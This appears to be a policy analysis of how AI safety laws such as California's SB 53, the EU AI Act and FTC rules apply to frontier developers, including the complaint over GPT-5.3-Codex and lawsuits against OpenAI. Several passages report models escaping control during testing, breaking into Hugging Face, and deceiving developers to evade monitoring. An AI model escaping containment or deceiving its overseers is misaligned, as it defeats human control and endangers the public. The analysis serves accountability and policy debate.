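Most kinds of *critical safety incident* involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so OpenAI may have had to report the attack only if the models deceived the company as well as escaping. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

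Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. It is unclear how a court would count violations. The maximum for a month of non-compliance would be $30 million if each day counted separately, but if a whole release counted as one violation, it would be $1 million, or about 18 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its April 2026 rate.

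The attorney general may also struggle to find out about violations. SB 53 protects employees who report them, but only those responsible for handling critical safety risks. An engineer who noticed during a surge in demand that a classifier was off might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity.

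The model did have some safeguards, including safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement (Fortune, 2026). The complaint concerned the protections against misalignment that OpenAI considered necessary only for models that could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

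The Midas Project found those tests unconvincing because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not violations of a framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could therefore be liable even if it had sincerely read the rule differently, although the court might consider the violation less severe.

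The exemption would be more useful in defending what OpenAI said about the release. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". A reader could take this to mean all the safeguards the framework requires at that level. If a court found the sentence misleading, OpenAI could still argue that its interpretation was reasonable.

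If the system card's explanation of the rule only clarified what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had no further duty, but if it narrowed the rule, that may have been a material change. OpenAI would then have had to publish a modified framework and a justification by about 7 March, and it is not known to have done so. In contract disputes, courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it. Doing the same under SB 53 would give developers a strong reason to write clearly, but no court is known to have decided whether the principle applies to that law.

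The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the allegation or is still considering it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 asks so little of companies. The two sides disagreed about what the rules required, even though OpenAI had chosen them itself.

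A similar dispute followed the attack on Hugging Face. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, though OpenAI had not given it that rating. This sort of breach is difficult to prove when the framework lets the developer rate its own models.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its title, but not SB 53. The suit could still rely on SB 53, because a company can violate the unfair competition law by breaking another statute.

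Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that the models had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not ruled on these claims.

Under the older laws, the state does not have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it can base its deception claim on any public assurance, including a blog post. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so it does not depend on a promise. If OpenAI broke its framework or an internal policy, the state can use that as evidence that the company's assurances were untrue.

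The remedies may also be stronger. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. At that maximum, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

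OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. If other labs have the same problem, that is a reason for common rules and may bear on whether OpenAI was unusually careless. It does less to answer the claim of deception, which depends on whether OpenAI's own statements were accurate.

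Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and complains that it mostly sent public information and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office still does not know how many similar incidents occurred. If even a state with subpoena powers has trouble learning what happened, customers who relied on the same assurances have little chance of checking them.

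Florida sued OpenAI under its consumer law in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that four of the suit's ten claims allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, and that the suit also names Sam Altman personally. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs bases the case partly on ChatGPT's effects on children. Harm to individual users would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, so broader laws like Florida's matter most for these cases.

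States can also obtain promises through negotiation. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" when OpenAI restructured. Even a binding promise worded that way would be hard to enforce, because a company can prioritise safety in many ways and still release a dangerous model.

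### How far each law reaches

SB 53 covers a surge in demand only indirectly. A developer whose framework promised to screen every request for help with biological weapons would violate that framework if it stopped screening some of them to save computing power. If the framework promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the attorney general would have to prove that the reduced safeguards were inappropriate. A developer must publish its risk assessments when it releases a model, but SB 53 does not expressly require a new report when demand surges.

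SB 53 is even less useful against misuse that a developer's framework never mentions. The surge of sexualised images from Grok fell outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so xAI's framework did not have to cover it. The attack plans that GAO obtained could in principle lead to mass casualties, but the law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

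The EU AI Act comes closer to covering unanticipated misuse. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks such as those to public safety and fundamental rights. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Every signatory must assess four risks named in the code (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and look for others.

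That search could turn up a harm nobody had listed. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker image generators can also make fake nude images of real people. The EU's newer ban on such tools deals with that harm more directly. The Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, that is $900 million.

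New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois plans to require annual audits from 2028. An auditor could find a broken promise without waiting for an accident or a whistleblower. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework will miss harms the framework omits.

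The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. This includes misleading claims that safeguards run on every request, even if they aren't in a published safety framework. The FTC could therefore act if a company made such a claim but quietly stopped checking requests during a surge in demand. For misuse that no statement mentioned, the FTC would have to show that the company's conduct was unfair, which requires evidence of substantial harm. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks it.

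An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It is unclear which of their statements, if any, the agency is examining.

The White House accord of 29 September is much weaker. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". Nobody can enforce the accord itself, but a company that advertised its compliance without having such controls might still face a claim of deception.

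| Law or agreement | Safeguards reduced in a surge | Misuse the framework never mentioned | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if this breaks the framework or makes a statement about catastrophic risk misleading | Generally no | In force; no penalty known |
| RAISE Act | Much like SB 53 | Generally no | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois audits | If the auditor examines safeguards under heavy traffic | Not if the audit follows the framework | Begin in 2028 |
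| EU AI Act and code | If this leaves a systemic risk unaddressed | Yes, if the risk is systemic | In force |
| FTC and state consumer laws | If the company misled people or acted unfairly | Sometimes | FTC inquiry confirmed; state suits pending |
| White House accord | No | No | Voluntary |

The state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and CBS News reports that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

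### Why vague promises are hard to enforce

Every law that relies on a company's own words is limited because a court can't enforce a promise unless it can tell what would break it. Two studies show how often AI companies' promises fail that test. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how much the companies had promised.

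| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they scored | 16 companies' public record on eight White House commitments | The text of 12 safety frameworks |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators, using evidence up to the end of 2024 | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% |
| Typical score | Mean of 53% | Median of 18% |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |

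Wang and colleagues took each indicator's wording directly from the commitments. A company scored a point only if it had published enough evidence that it kept that part of its promise. A zero doesn't prove a breach, since the company might have acted without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting.

Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 117, about one in four. If each awarded points about half the time, they would have agreed on roughly half by chance, so the 76% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers identified ambiguous wording as a main cause of their disagreements. A company and a regulator would probably disagree more often because they have opposing interests.

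The promise to protect children is hard to score because the White House text never specifies how much protection is enough. Meta got the point for working with child protection organisations, even though Wang and colleagues noted that its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Withholding the point would also have been defensible. The average score for watermarking, 92%, is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Companies that did make them averaged 84%.

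Protection of model weights had the lowest score. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds, so the average can't exceed 20.8%. The 17% figure is presumably correct. Some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but outsiders can't confirm that those companies kept their promise.

Stelling and colleagues judged the frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored discretionary phrases such as "we may consider" lower than firm commitments. This suits a study of accountability, because a company that says it *may* pause development has kept its word whether or not it pauses.

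The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational. They could not check how well companies manage risk in practice, and they had to use judgement in awarding scores. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The score for Anthropic predates the version of its policy that dropped the pledge to pause.

Stelling and colleagues also combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion, which gives a standard that is harder to call unrealistic. A company that adopted all of these leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which includes who makes safety decisions and who audits them. The median there was 20%, while the best practices combined would score 75%. Most companies could therefore make much firmer promises by copying what competitors had already written.

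They also found almost nothing in the frameworks about unanticipated misuse. No company scored above 10% on identifying kinds of risk it had not already listed. Stricter enforcement of the frameworks under SB 53 can't make up for this, because they contain hardly any commitments on such misuse.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, its lawyers may advise it to promise less. It might replace "we will" with "we may", or move detailed commitments out of the legally binding document. It might also avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since every public statement could become evidence against it.

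Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate frameworks for legal purposes, which may be an early sign of this. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's older policy instead of its separate framework because the older policy was more comprehensive. If only the separate framework is binding, a company could weaken its fuller policy without breaching SB 53's rules on frameworks.

A court does not have to accept that division. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and both companies' older policies appear to meet that definition. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies whatever a document is called. But until a court rules, companies have an incentive to keep the binding text short.

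Companies can weaken promises without legal pressure too. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025, after releasing a model that exceeded the cybersecurity ones. SB 53 became law the following month, so it could not have made xAI liable for breaking the draft, though xAI may have anticipated the law. Voluntary promises are therefore a poor baseline for judging how much liability discourages companies from making specific promises.

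The size of the penalty also matters. SB 53's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a promise, and a 50% chance of paying that maximum if it does. The expected penalty is $50,000, which should hardly deter a company with billions in revenue from making the promise. If keeping the promise later means delaying a model at a cost of $100 million, the expected penalty for breaking it is $500,000, which is unlikely to persuade the company to wait. The probabilities and the cost of delay are invented, but the example shows why penalties alone may not be enough to make companies keep their promises. Higher penalties would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but would also discourage them from making any.

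A legislature can best answer the objection by setting minimum content, so that companies no longer choose how little to promise. SB 53 specifies the topics a company must address, but not how much it must commit to on each. A company must describe how it uses outside evaluators, for example, but could comply with a vague description. A stricter law could require a measurable threshold for each listed danger, name who decides whether a model has crossed it, and specify what must happen next. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

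Requiring minimum content in published statements has drawbacks. Legislators may choose the wrong threshold, a detailed rule can become outdated within months, and a company might drop its own better practices and do only what the law requires. These are good reasons to let a regulator update the details and to reward companies that promise more, for example by lowering the penalty when a company reports a failure promptly and honestly.

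A legislature could also address surges and unforeseen misuse without predicting either. It could require each developer to state what happens to requests when a classifier is unavailable, and to review new kinds of harmful use within a fixed number of days. The first rule would be fairly easy to write because there are only two options, letting unchecked requests through or holding them back. The second would be harder. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a developed process for discovering new risks, so a legislature would have little to copy.
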